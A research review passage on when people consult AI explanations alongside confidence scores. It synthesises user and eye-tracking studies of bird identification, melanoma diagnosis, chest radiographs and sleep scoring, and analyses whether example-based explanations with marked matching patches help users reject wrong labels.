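Consulting an explanation takes time, and it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a user's current answer has a probability $e$ of being wrong. If looking would correct a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoil a right one with probability $s$, the expected gain in accuracy is

$$G = e\,r - (1 - e)\,s$$

If a mistake costs $V$ and looking costs $C$, measured in the same units, the user should look when $G \times V > C$.

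A low score does not necessarily make $e$ large. In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, one group judged labels from a softmax classifier without any explanation. The appendix gives the number of answers and the users' accuracy below each score threshold, so we can calculate accuracy within bands of scores. To apply the formula in the last column of the table below, we made up two figures, assuming that looking at the explanation would correct a third of wrong answers and spoil 3% of right ones.

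| Score | Answers | AI's labels that were right | Users' answers that were right | Gain from looking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 224 | 9% | 92% | −0.2 |
| 30% to 50% | 319 | 11% | 78% | +5.1 |
| 50% to 80% | 453 | 34% | 67% | +9.0 |
| 80% to 95% | 296 | 69% | 76% | +5.7 |
| 95% or more | 505 | 95% | 95% | −1.3 |

For scores between 50% and 80%, users were wrong 33.1% of the time, so the gain from looking at the explanation is 0.331 × ⅓ − 0.669 × 0.03, or about 9 percentage points. If a look takes 4 seconds and a mistake takes 100 seconds to correct, each look saves an average of 9 seconds of correction time, more than the 4 seconds it takes. Looking also saves time overall in the two neighbouring bands, where the gain exceeds 4 points, but at the highest and lowest scores it takes more time than it saves.

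Users needed little help with the lowest scores because nearly all of those labels were wrong and users rejected most of them. When the task is only to accept or reject a label, a very low score can be almost as useful as a very high one, and the explanation is most worth checking when the score is middling. Someone who had to name the bird themselves would still want help when the score was 20%.

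The range of confidence scores where explanations are useful depends on how the researchers chose the images. In the 2021 experiment, low-scoring labels were right as often as high-scoring ones. Users who saw only the confidence score averaged 77% accuracy on ImageNet labels scored below 30%, so consulting an explanation could help more at low scores in that experiment.

Users cannot do this calculation for each image because they don't know how likely they are to be wrong. They have to go by how unsure they feel, which can mislead them. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with bird species, users were right on only 46% of the labels scored between 50% and 80%. Of the 451 labels in that band, 374 were wrong, so at least two thirds of the users' mistakes came from accepting wrong labels. Many of these users would have had good reason to look at an explanation, but someone who finds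 a wrong label convincing may feel no need to.

### What people say they do

In both the 2022 study and *PCNN*, any explanation appeared with the label, so users did not choose whether to see it. In the 2022 appendices, Nguyen and colleagues suggest why users rejected some correct labels. For instance, all three users who saw one photograph of a California gull rejected the correct label, and the researchers point out that the explanation had not marked the bird's wing tips. This is their interpretation of the picture, and it assumes that the users had studied the explanation.

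*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports on eight sleep scorers, each with at least four years' experience, who used two versions of an AI program. One version only marked brief awakenings. The other also showed the program's confidence over time and a chart of the signals that had contributed to each mark. At the end, the scorers answered open-ended questions about working with the AI, and in their answers they described how they had used the explanations. The researchers translated the answers from German and edited them lightly.

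Scorers described several habits in their answers. Besides the scorer quoted earlier, one wrote that explanations "definitely helped" in cases of uncertainty and often settled the matter. Another wrote, "Explanations were the confirmation for me", which suggests that this scorer looked at them after reaching a view. A third described checking why the software had marked an event and then deciding, "as always", who was right. This sounds more like a routine than a response to doubt. Others said that explanations had partly convinced them, or had helped without being decisive.

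One scorer, working with the version that gave no explanations, checked only the stretches the software had marked and finished in 5 minutes, compared with a median of 18. This scorer wrote that the software was right 95% of the time, but had the lowest accuracy of the eight scorers when measured against the experts' consensus. Someone who trusts the software this much may rarely doubt it enough to look more closely.

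The scorers also rated the parts of the display from 1 to 10. The chart of contributing signals averaged 8.4 and the trace of confidence over time averaged 8.5. The bar showing a single confidence value for each event, which is the closest equivalent to an image classifier's confidence score, averaged 6.5. These averages are rough because there were only eight raters, but they don't suggest that the scorers saw explanations as a fallback for when the confidence display failed them.

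Self-reports of effort can also be wrong. One scorer felt that checking went much faster with the transparent version. This person was 1.5 times faster with it when help was available from the start, but took about twice as long with it when reviewing their own earlier marks. Across the group, phases with the transparent version took roughly twice as long as those without it. We can't infer from these times how often scorers would have chosen to consult the explanations, because the protocol required scorers to engage with them.

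### Revealing explanations one at a time

An experimenter can observe how many explanations people want by revealing them one by one. Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) did this in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, with 32 volunteers from their institution and 70 small, blurry photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories such as truck and cat. They chose many photographs that people or classifiers find difficult. Participants first named the object, then saw the AI's label. While they remained unconvinced, they could click through up to five explanations. Two were maps of important pixels, two showed similar training images, and one marked the smallest area that would change the label if covered.

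Chan and colleagues also proposed a model of how each explanation affects the user. The user starts with a degree of belief in each label, $b_1(a)$, and updates it after each explanation $e_t$:

$$b_{t+1}(a) \propto b_t(a) \times q(e_t, a)$$

Here $q(e_t, a)$ is how likely the user thinks this explanation would be if label $a$ were true. (The published formula contains another factor, but it is the same for every label and cancels out.) Suppose a user is 60% sure that a photograph shows a cat and 40% sure that it shows a dog, and the AI's label is "dog". If the explanation seems three times as likely for a photograph of a dog as for one of a cat, the odds change from 60:40 to 60:120, and the user now favours "dog" at 67%. A user who was 95% sure of "cat" would go from 95:5 to 95:15 and still favour "cat" at 86%.

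This gives people a reason to stop when they are sure. If no likely explanation is strong enough to change their answer, looking at one takes effort without helping them decide. But Chan and colleagues did not model the decision to stop. Their formula describes only how people's beliefs change while they keep looking.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw the explanations in random order, and another could see only the type each participant had named as their favourite at the start. For the third, a program called Ardent learned from each person's final answers which explanations tended to persuade them and showed those first.

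| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 50.0% |
| People alone (their first answers) | 72.5% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with their favourite explanation | 75.7% |
| People with explanations in Ardent's order | 83.4% |

People in the Ardent group clicked through 31.4% fewer explanations than those who saw them in random order, and were more accurate. The cost-benefit rule predicts this result if the explanations most useful to each person came first. Choosing a favourite in advance was no better than a random order, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on what people say they want from explanations.

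Participants in the random group also viewed fewer explanations as the session went on, although the way the explanations were presented had not changed. Chan and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, which in terms of the rule means that looking at an explanation took more effort. But participants may also have learned that another explanation seldom changed their minds, and so expected to gain less from looking.

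These counts show that people adjust how much they consult explanations, but not that a low score prompted them to. Chan and colleagues report the counts by group and over time rather than by the AI's or the user's confidence. Clicks are also ambiguous, since people may stop because they are convinced or because they have given up.

### Less time when the AI agrees

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* provides evidence about disagreement, but it used student records instead of images. Participants predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would complete their studies or drop out, from details such as grades and tuition debts. For each student, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. The analysis covered 283 people in four groups. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw which details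 had influenced the AI, shown through coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

In the later sessions, the researchers checked participants' attention by hiding an instruction inside one explanation that told them to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. Everyone shown it had already given the right answer, the AI had agreed, and the case was the easiest of the set. The result therefore shows how little attention people pay to an explanation when they have no reason to question the answer, though the researchers first took it to mean that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. A few participants may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

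Final answers given in under 2 seconds were right 75% of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 67% of the time, so the people who answered quickly were not simply careless. We would expect this pattern if people moved on quickly from easy cases and spent longer on hard ones.

The clearest difference in timing was between agreement and disagreement. When the AI agreed with their first answer, participants took only 54% as long over the second. Some of this has nothing to do with explanations, because people who saw none also took less time when the AI agreed. But the text explanation made decisions about four times as long as having no explanation. If someone without an explanation takes 4 seconds when the AI disagrees, these two ratios give the following times:

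| | AI disagrees | AI agrees |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Text explanation | 15.9 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Added by the text | 11.9 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

People apparently spent less time on the text when the AI agreed with them, but on average they did not skip it. They also took longer over the second answer when they had taken longer over the first. The researchers suggest that this reflects doubt, which would be a separate reason for looking longer.

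Participants changed their answer 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Compared with no explanation, the odds of changing were 6.5 times higher with the text and 4.9 times higher with the bar chart, although both estimates are very imprecise. Highlighting had no significant effect, even though it conveyed the same information. Participants changed their answer more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), but they still gave up many correct answers.

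The analysis provides evidence that disagreement leads people to consult an explanation, and some evidence that doubt does too. It does not include a confidence score, so it cannot show whether a low score has the same effect.

### Other ways people might behave

People may look at every explanation out of habit. The hidden instruction makes it unlikely that they read every one closely, and the falling number of clicks in Chan and colleagues' random group shows that people don't always open as many as they can, but neither finding rules out a quick glance each time. A glance may be enough for a picture, because someone can see at once that three lorikeets look nothing like the bird in the photograph, whereas a paragraph about a student's grades takes time to read.

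The text and the bar chart affected both how long people took and what they answered, so people probably looked at them. But people can respond to an explanation without taking in its content. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants with no experience of AI who saw the text switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%), so they either skimmed the text or could not use it to judge the AI. The researchers compare this to a person noticing that a chatbot has cited a source but not checking it.

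The same study offers some evidence that the averages don't conceal two groups, one that always reads explanations and one that never does. After accounting for factors such as agreement and the type of explanation, lasting differences between participants explained only about a quarter of the remaining variation in time (0.165 out of 0.666). Most of the rest came from the same person taking different amounts of time on different cases. This is consistent with people reading selectively, although interruptions and wandering attention would have the same effect.

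It is harder to rule out that people decide first and then look at the explanation for confirmation, as one of the sleep scorers reported. Participants may have been doing this when they spent time on the text even though the AI already agreed with them. But if people only looked for confirmation, the text and the bar chart should not have made them more willing to change their answers. The same person may look for confirmation when the AI agrees and use the explanation to reconsider when it disagrees.

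To separate them, a researcher would need to know what the user thought before looking. Asking for a first answer reveals this, but it may also change what the user does next. The longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed. The researchers think people become attached to a choice they have worked on, so an experiment that makes everyone commit to an answer first may lead people to look for confirmation more than they would with an ordinary screen.

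## How the order of looking differs between people

Eye tracking records what people look at without first asking them for an answer they might then feel committed to. It could show whether some users look first at the confidence score and others at the explanation. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which clinicians judged medical images shown beside an AI's diagnosis. Neither study describes a confidence score on the screen, so the results concern how clinicians divide their attention between the image, the diagnosis and the explanation.

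### From gaze to an order

An eye tracker estimates many times a second where a person is looking. Software then picks out the fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within one degree of visual angle for at least 100 milliseconds. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the photograph, the score and the explanation, and record the order in which fixations fall in them, for instance photograph, score, photograph, explanation.

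The time of a person's first fixation on each area shows the order in which they reached the areas. Dwell time is the total time they spent looking at an area across all visits, and a simple transition count is the number of times they moved from one area to another. Neither shows which area they looked at first.

Eye trackers also can't always show which of two nearby areas a person is looking at. In the same study, the average error was 0.76 degrees at a distance of about 60 cm, or roughly 8 mm on the screen. A score printed directly under the label could easily be that close to it, so the tracker might not distinguish reading the score from reading the label. Researchers would have to move the two apart, which may change how people read the screen.

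A person's first fixation may reveal little about their strategy, because it may simply be where their eyes happened to land. Participants in that study chose between two images, and where they looked last predicted their choice 76% of the time, but where they looked first did not predict it. Whether someone looked at the score before the explanation is probably more informative than their first fixation.

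Averages can hide the order in which people look, even when the recording is perfect. Suppose every user looks at a photograph for 2 seconds. Half then read the score for 1 second and study three neighbours for 3 seconds, while the other half study the neighbours first and then read the score.

| | Users who read the score first | Users who look at the explanation first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
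| First look at the score | after 2 s | after 5 s | after 3.5 s |
| First look at the explanation | after 3 s | after 2 s | after 2.5 s |
| Dwell time on the score | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Dwell time on the explanation | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Transitions | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Half the users looked at the explanation first, and the rest looked at the score first. Averaging their times makes it seem that users look at the explanation after 2.5 seconds and the score a second later, but nobody reached either item at the average time. Dwell times and the number of transitions were the same in both groups, so a study would have to report how many users reached the score first to show the difference.

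*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* gives an example of people differing in where they look first. On the screen that gave advice without explanations, the 16 participants took 19.4 seconds on average to look at the advice. Six of them looked there first, so the other ten must have averaged about half a minute. When the screen also gave reasons for the advice, seven participants looked first at the area containing the advice and its reasons, eight at the shift plan they had to judge, and one at a list of rule violations. Each participant saw each version only once, so these counts can't show whether anyone habitually started in the same place.

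### Dermatologists looking for melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of skin. Fifty completed the study on their own computers while a webcam tracked their eyes, and 25 more wore a dedicated eye-tracking device. (The accuracy analysis counts 51 webcam participants.) Everyone judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again without being told they were the same. This time the AI also named the visual characteristics that supported its diagnosis and outlined them on the image. Everything appeared at once, so the dermatologists could look at it in any order.

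Average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations, a gain of less than half an image per person out of 16. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was significant among webcam participants (77.8% to 81.0%) but not among the 25 with the dedicated device (84.0% to 86.3%). Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the improvement could have come from having seen the images before. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because studies of radiologists have found that doctors remember medical images poorly.

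The researchers counted the fixations on each case and compared cases where the dermatologist's diagnosis matched the AI's with cases where it did not.

| Average fixations per case | Diagnosis alone | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam, agreed with the AI | 8.2 | 9.8 | +1.6 |
| Webcam, disagreed | 13.4 | 17.1 | +3.7 |
| Dedicated device, agreed | 19.4 | 22.6 | +3.2 |
| Dedicated device, disagreed | 24.9 | 28.7 | +3.8 |

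Dermatologists looked around considerably more when they disagreed with the AI, even when there was no explanation to read. If they had turned to the explanation mainly when they disagreed, it should have added many more fixations in those cases. With the dedicated eye tracker, it added almost the same number whether they agreed or disagreed. With the webcam, it added 2.1 more fixations when they disagreed, but the published confidence intervals imply that the standard error of this difference is about as large. Since a fixation lasted 0.31 seconds on average, people looked at the screen with explanations for only about a second longer.

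These counts cover the whole case, and Chanda and colleagues do not report how many of the fixations fell on the explanation. Some dermatologists may have looked at the explanation for several seconds and spent less time on the image. The comparison also uses final diagnoses, so someone who disagreed at first, read the explanation and then agreed with the AI counts as agreeing. The "agreed" rows may therefore include some of the consultation that disagreement prompted.

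More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. On the dedicated eye-tracking device, the correlation between experience and fixations was −0.78 for the diagnosis alone and −0.61 with explanations. The webcam correlations were not significant. Chanda and colleagues think experienced doctors search an image more efficiently. The correlation was slightly weaker when explanations were on the screen, whereas we would expect it to be stronger if experienced doctors were also skipping the explanations. Experience was unrelated to how much a dermatologist's accuracy improved with explanations.

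Difficulty made less difference. The researchers measured it by how evenly the dermatologists split over an image, using entropy,

$$H = -p \log p - (1 - p) \log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the share who diagnosed melanoma. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when they split evenly. With explanations on the screen, its correlation with fixations was 0.13 in both the webcam and the device data, but 0.01 when the researchers combined them. The dedicated device recorded about twice as many fixations as the webcam, and the dermatologists who wore it were more accurate, so they probably disagreed less. Combining the data would then mix high fixation counts with low difficulty scores and mask the weak relationship within each group.

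The study reports total fixations but not the order in which people looked at things. The webcam software recorded the time and position of each look, and the researchers have published their fixation data, so someone could try to reconstruct the order. Data from the dedicated eye tracker would be better for this, because webcam tracking is less precise.

### Chest radiographs and an explanation behind a button

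In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied how people's gaze moves between an AI's advice and the image. The 56 participants were medical students on clinical placements, resident physicians and attending physicians. They each judged whether each of 24 chest radiographs showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 and wrong for six, and participants did not know how reliable it was.

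Half the participants also had a button labelled "View evidence". It opened a card that suggested where on the radiograph to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no confidence score, heatmap or example images. Han and colleagues call this a verifiable explanation, because it directs people back to the image to check the advice.

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. When the advice was wrong, those with the button moved their gaze between the advice and the radiograph an average of 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for those without it. They also looked at the radiograph for longer, 5.12 seconds compared with 4.26. Both groups spent roughly two thirds of their time on the radiograph, so the group with the button took longer overall but divided their time in much the same way.

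Han and colleagues' coefficients imply that the button raised the number of transitions plus one by 36% when the advice was wrong and 17% when it was right. The coefficients for the logarithm of that number are 0.311 for wrong advice and 0.311 − 0.155 = 0.156 for right advice, and $e^{0.311} = 1.36$ and $e^{0.156} = 1.17$. This fits the idea that people check more when something looks wrong. But the same six radiographs always came with wrong advice, and they may have been unusual in other ways. The researchers adjusted for a rough rating of difficulty, which can't fully rule this out.

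The two groups also differed in training, which the main analysis did not adjust for. Of the 28 participants with the button, 15 were students and five were attending physicians, compared with 11 and seven in the other group. If less experienced people look around more, as they did among the dermatologists, some of the extra transitions may have been due to inexperience rather than the button.

The study data combine using the button to open the explanation card with zooming in on the radiograph, so they don't show how often people opened the card, or whether they did so before or after examining the image. Without the button, participants rejected 51.2% of the wrong advice, 17.3% after zooming in and 33.9% without any recorded action, presumably after just looking at the radiograph.

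People rejected wrong advice slightly more often with the button (56.5%), but Han and colleagues do not claim that the button improved diagnosis. Like the melanoma study, theirs does not establish the order in which people looked. It counts movements in both directions between the advice and the image, but does not report whether people looked at the advice or the image first.

### Looking without changing the decision

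Two studies of other kinds of decisions suggest caution about treating gaze as a sign that an explanation had an effect. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for simulated patients. They then saw an AI's recommendation and four explanations, and could revise their prescriptions. They saw no confidence score as such, but one explanation described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

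Doctors fixated on the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe (962 fixations) than when it was safe (704). Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance with so few doctors. The doctors were more likely to reject unsafe advice, but there was no clear sign that they used the explanations to do so. How much they looked was unrelated to how far the AI changed their doses.

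How much the doctors looked at an explanation also did not reflect how useful they found it. They rated the one based on examples from the training data at 1.4 out of 4, well below the average of 3.2 for explanations in general. Yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than at any of the other three. It contained a lot of text, which takes longer to read than a chart.

In the nurse-scheduling study, adding reasons made participants look at the advice more but did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted. Participants who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions, perhaps because they relied more on their own judgement.

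### Knowledge of the subject

In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues used a short bird-identification test to divide 69 people into 41 experts and 28 non-experts. Participants named the species in each of 12 photographs, saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and answered again. Half of the AI's answers were wrong and, independently, half of the explanations described the predicted species incorrectly.

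Experts were right 56.9% of the time with the AI's help, about 9 points more than on their own, and they rejected its wrong answers more often than non-experts did. When the explanation was accurate, non-experts were more likely than experts to switch to the AI's correct answer. Non-experts were right 48.8% of the time with accurate explanations (82 of 168 answers) and 42.9% with inaccurate ones (72 of 168). This gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it is weak evidence that non-experts depended more on the content of the explanation.

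Every participant had to press a button to reveal the explanation before moving on, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have opened it less often. The experiment also varied how confident the explanations sounded, with some saying that the bird was "definitely" the predicted species and others that it "might be", regardless of whether the AI was right. The wording had no significant effect on how much people relied on the AI. A numerical confidence score displayed apart from the explanation might have a different effect.

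Familiarity also changes how long people take to respond. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people a classifier's labels for handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. Some digits were familiar and others came from Kannada, an Indian script the participants did not know. Response times and ratings of the explanations' helpfulness differed markedly between the two. Since response times include reading the digit, they do not show how much of the difference came from looking at the examples.

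### Knowledge of AI

People who understand classifiers might be more curious about how they work. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of the Merlin bird-identification app for about an hour each. They chose people with different combinations of bird and AI knowledge, from beginners in both to ornithologists and AI specialists. They showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation that Merlin might offer, including heatmaps and similar photographs.

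Participants who knew a lot about AI or were especially interested in birds wanted more explanation. All 20 wanted information that would help them use the app better. They generally preferred explanations that pointed to parts of the bird, because these resembled how people explain an identification to each other.

Users also wanted explanations for reasons other than doubt about a particular label. Some wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, take photographs that the app could recognise more easily, or give the developers feedback. A learner might open the explanation for a label with a score of 95% because it is a reliable example to learn from. This is a sensible way to use the app, though it would look like a departure from the confidence-first strategy.

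The participants expressed these intentions about mock-ups, and only five of the 20 had a strong background in AI. Greater interest may not lead to better use, as the 11 machine-learning researchers in the 2021 experiment were no more accurate than lay users. None of this evidence shows whether people who know about AI look at the score earlier or later than others.

### Willingness to think effortfully

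People differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard about a problem, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. People who score high might study an explanation even when the confidence score is enough to decide on. None of the four eye-tracking studies with AI advice examined whether gaze varies with this trait.

The Merlin interviews offer only indirect support, because being very interested in birds is different from liking effort in general. A keen birdwatcher might read everything about a warbler but skip the explanation for a tax form. People's effort also changes within a session. Participants in Chan and colleagues' study opened fewer explanations as the experiment went on, though their personalities presumably stayed the same.

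People might also make more effort when a mistake would have serious consequences. In the chest-radiograph study, half the participants read case descriptions saying that an error could delay treatment, and the other half read descriptions of routine reviews. The difference in descriptions had no significant effect on transitions or on time spent looking at the image. But Han and colleagues did not check whether the first group felt that more was at stake, and the descriptions may not have had that effect.

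### Screen layout

People may read the score first because it is large, or because it is at the top left. Researchers can keep position from biasing their results by varying it. Nagendran and colleagues moved the four explanations to different corners from one case to the next, and the study of image preferences put each image on the left or right at random. The chest-radiograph study kept everything in the same place, which made it easier to assign fixations to areas but meant the researchers could not tell whether people looked at something because of its position or its content.

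Researchers could also vary the layout to learn whether users choose what to look at first by its content or its position. They could put the score on the left for half the images and on the right for the other half, with the explanation on the opposite side. A user who looks at the score first in both layouts is choosing by content, while one who always starts on the left is choosing by position. If the score were always on the left, researchers would record both users as reading the score first.

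An item's form also affects how easily researchers can measure the order of looking. A score takes a fraction of a second to read. A heatmap laid over the photograph occupies the same area, so an eye tracker can't distinguish looking at the bird from looking at the colours on top of it. Similar photographs in a separate row would make the order much easier to measure.

### Differences between people and differences between images

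Suppose a study finds that users read the score first on half of all images. Half the users might always do so and the others never, or all users might do so on half the images. To separate these cases, researchers need each person to judge many images. If $p_i$ is the share of images on which user $i$ reads the score first, and $\bar{p}$ is the average share, the total variation divides into two parts:

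$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \overline{p_i(1 - p_i)}$$

The first term on the right is the variance between people, and the second is the variance within each person from image to image. If users read the score first on half of the images on average, the total variance is 0.25. If half the users always read the score first and half never do, all of the variance is between people. If half the users read it first on 70% of images and the other half on 30%, the variance between people is 0.04, or 16% of the total. Most of the variance is then within each person, even though the two groups clearly differ.

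People can look more different than they are when the number of images is small. A user who reads the score first half the time in the long run would typically deviate from 50% by about 12.5 percentage points in a sample of 16 images. Differences between users have to exceed this variation before they count as evidence of lasting habits. The sleep scorers described such habits, but no one measured how consistently they followed them.

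If everyone sees the same images, researchers can check whether people change their order of looking on the same images. In the melanoma study, fixations varied with both the dermatologist's experience and the difficulty of the image. The correlation with experience was larger, but this doesn't mean experience mattered more, because the researchers averaged each dermatologist's fixations over many images before relating them to experience, which removed much of the random variation. They related difficulty to fixations on individual cases, where that variation remained.

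Expertise can also affect which images leave a person in doubt. An expert and a beginner might both consult the explanation only when unsure, but the expert might be unsure only about gulls and the beginner about nearly every bird. Their recordings would look very different even though they followed the same strategy. A researcher could test for this by asking users after each image how sure they were before looking at the explanation, then comparing experts and beginners who gave the same answer.

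## Which nearest-neighbour explanations repay consulting

Whether similar photographs help a user judge a label depends on which ones the system picks and what it marks on them. A beginner who can't tell two gulls apart may consult the photographs and still accept the wrong species. Most of the evidence comes from bird-identification studies from 2022 to 2024, in which people accepted or rejected labels from classifiers built on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

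### Why close matches persuade

The system picks neighbours because they resemble the input, so they will look somewhat convincing even when the label is wrong. If $M$ stands for "the neighbours look like the input", Bayes' rule gives the weight that a user should put on the match:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid M)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid M)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(M \mid \text{right})}{P(M \mid \text{wrong})}$$

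The figures in this example are invented, and each label is initially as likely to be right as wrong. If neighbours look convincing for 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, a convincing set raises the probability that the label is right from 50% to 90%. Telling lorikeets from bee eaters might be like this. For two species of tern, neighbours might look convincing for 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones, so a convincing set would raise the probability only to 54%. A user who gives convincing neighbours the same weight in both cases will accept many wrong tern labels.

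She may not be able to tell from the confidence score that a label is wrong, because the classifier computes the score and the neighbours from the same features. If those features barely separate two species, a wrong label can have both a high score and three or five photographs that seem to support it. One test in *PCNN* suggests that a single resemblance can be weak evidence. A program looked at a classifier's most probable bird species and chose the one whose closest photograph was most similar to the input. It was right 60.2% of the time, while the classifier's own first choice was right 85.8% of the time.

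The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that example-based explanations have often increased people's reliance on AI predictions, including incorrect ones. In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, the voting classifier mislabelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher, and all four users who saw its neighbours accepted the label. A different classifier made the same mistake, but its screen marked the matching parts of the photographs, and all three of its users rejected the label. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so the group results are better evidence.

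### Marking the parts that match

The voting classifier compares whole images, so a shared background can decide the label. It labelled a photograph of an ibex (a wild goat) as a parachute because the photograph showed clouds in a blue sky, as many parachute photographs do. Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers that compare parts of images instead. Both start with the 50 training photographs that the voting classifier ranks closest, and both divide each image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches.

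EMD-Corr looks for the cheapest way to match the patches of one image to those of the other. It minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij} f_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between patch $i$ of the input and patch $j$ of the training photograph, and $f_{ij}$ is the weight that the method assigns to that pair. It then judges the photograph by the five pairs with the largest weights. CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find a counterpart for each patch, discards patches that seem irrelevant, and adds up the similarity of the five best remaining pairs. Each classifier reorders the 50 photographs and takes the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five photographs that carry the winning label, with boxes around the five matching patches.

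The experiment had 709 users, about 60 for each combination of screen and image collection. Each user judged 30 labels, about half of them right. Two of the six screens showed the same kind of neighbours as EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr but hid the boxes. The bird images came from CUB, a collection of 200 species. Everyone saw six reference photographs of the predicted species before each bird question.

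The paper gives each group's accuracy, $A$, and the share of labels the group accepted, $R$. Because half the labels were correct, the group must have accepted $A + R - 50\%$ of the correct ones. For plain neighbours on birds, that is 64.75 + 81.53 − 50, or 96.3%. The table uses this calculation where the paper's text gives no figure.

| Screen | Birds: correct labels accepted | Birds: wrong labels rejected | Birds: accuracy | Birds: $d'$ | ImageNet: accuracy |
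|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 | 81.6% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 | 75.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.9% | 35.4% | 64.1% | 1.09 | 77.7% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 1.04 | 78.9% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% | 1.17 | 77.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 | 77.2% |

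On bird images, users with plain neighbours caught 33.22% of the classifier's errors, fewer than the 41.22% caught by users with no explanation. CHM-Corr users caught 53.45%, but they also rejected 14% of the correct labels, compared with 10% for users without an explanation and 4% for users with plain neighbours. Both groups that saw boxes were significantly more accurate than each of the other four groups.

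The groups worked with different classifiers and images, so the fairest comparisons are between showing and hiding the boxes with the same classifier and method of choosing neighbours. Showing the boxes raised accuracy on birds by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4 points for CHM-Corr.

Did the boxes help people see differences between species, or only make them stricter? Someone who rejects extra labels at random gains nothing on a balanced test. Someone who starts rejecting the labels they find least convincing can gain without having learned anything new about the birds. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two with the measure

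$$d' = z(a_{\text{right}}) - z(a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong labels that people accept, and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. For CHM-Corr with boxes, $z(0.860)$ is 1.08 and $z(0.466)$ is −0.09, so $d'$ is 1.17. With the boxes hidden it is also 1.17, and for EMD-Corr the two values are nearly equal as well.

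By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the boxes made users stricter but barely changed their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. Being stricter helped because the other groups had accepted far too many labels for a test in which half were wrong. The result is not conclusive, because the measure assumes that users' impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and pooling answers from different people can distort it. But the result is consistent with one of Nguyen and colleagues' suggestions, that users lost confidence in the AI when they saw boxes on the background.

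They also suggest that plain neighbours are too alike. They measured the variety among the five photographs and found less variety in the plain sets. But they measured only images on which every user with plain neighbours had failed and every CHM-Corr user had succeeded, so the finding describes the cases most favourable to CHM-Corr.

On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group without explanations scored highest. It rejected about 71% of the wrong labels, while users with plain neighbours rejected about 56%. Part of this gap may be due to the groups seeing different images, but they can be compared on one image, a tow truck that two classifiers both labelled "cab". Every user who saw no explanation rejected the label, while three of the six who saw EMD-Corr's neighbours, with or without boxes, accepted it. Most people know what a tow truck looks like, so the photographs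 of cabs apparently led some users to accept a label they would otherwise have rejected.

### Showing the alternatives

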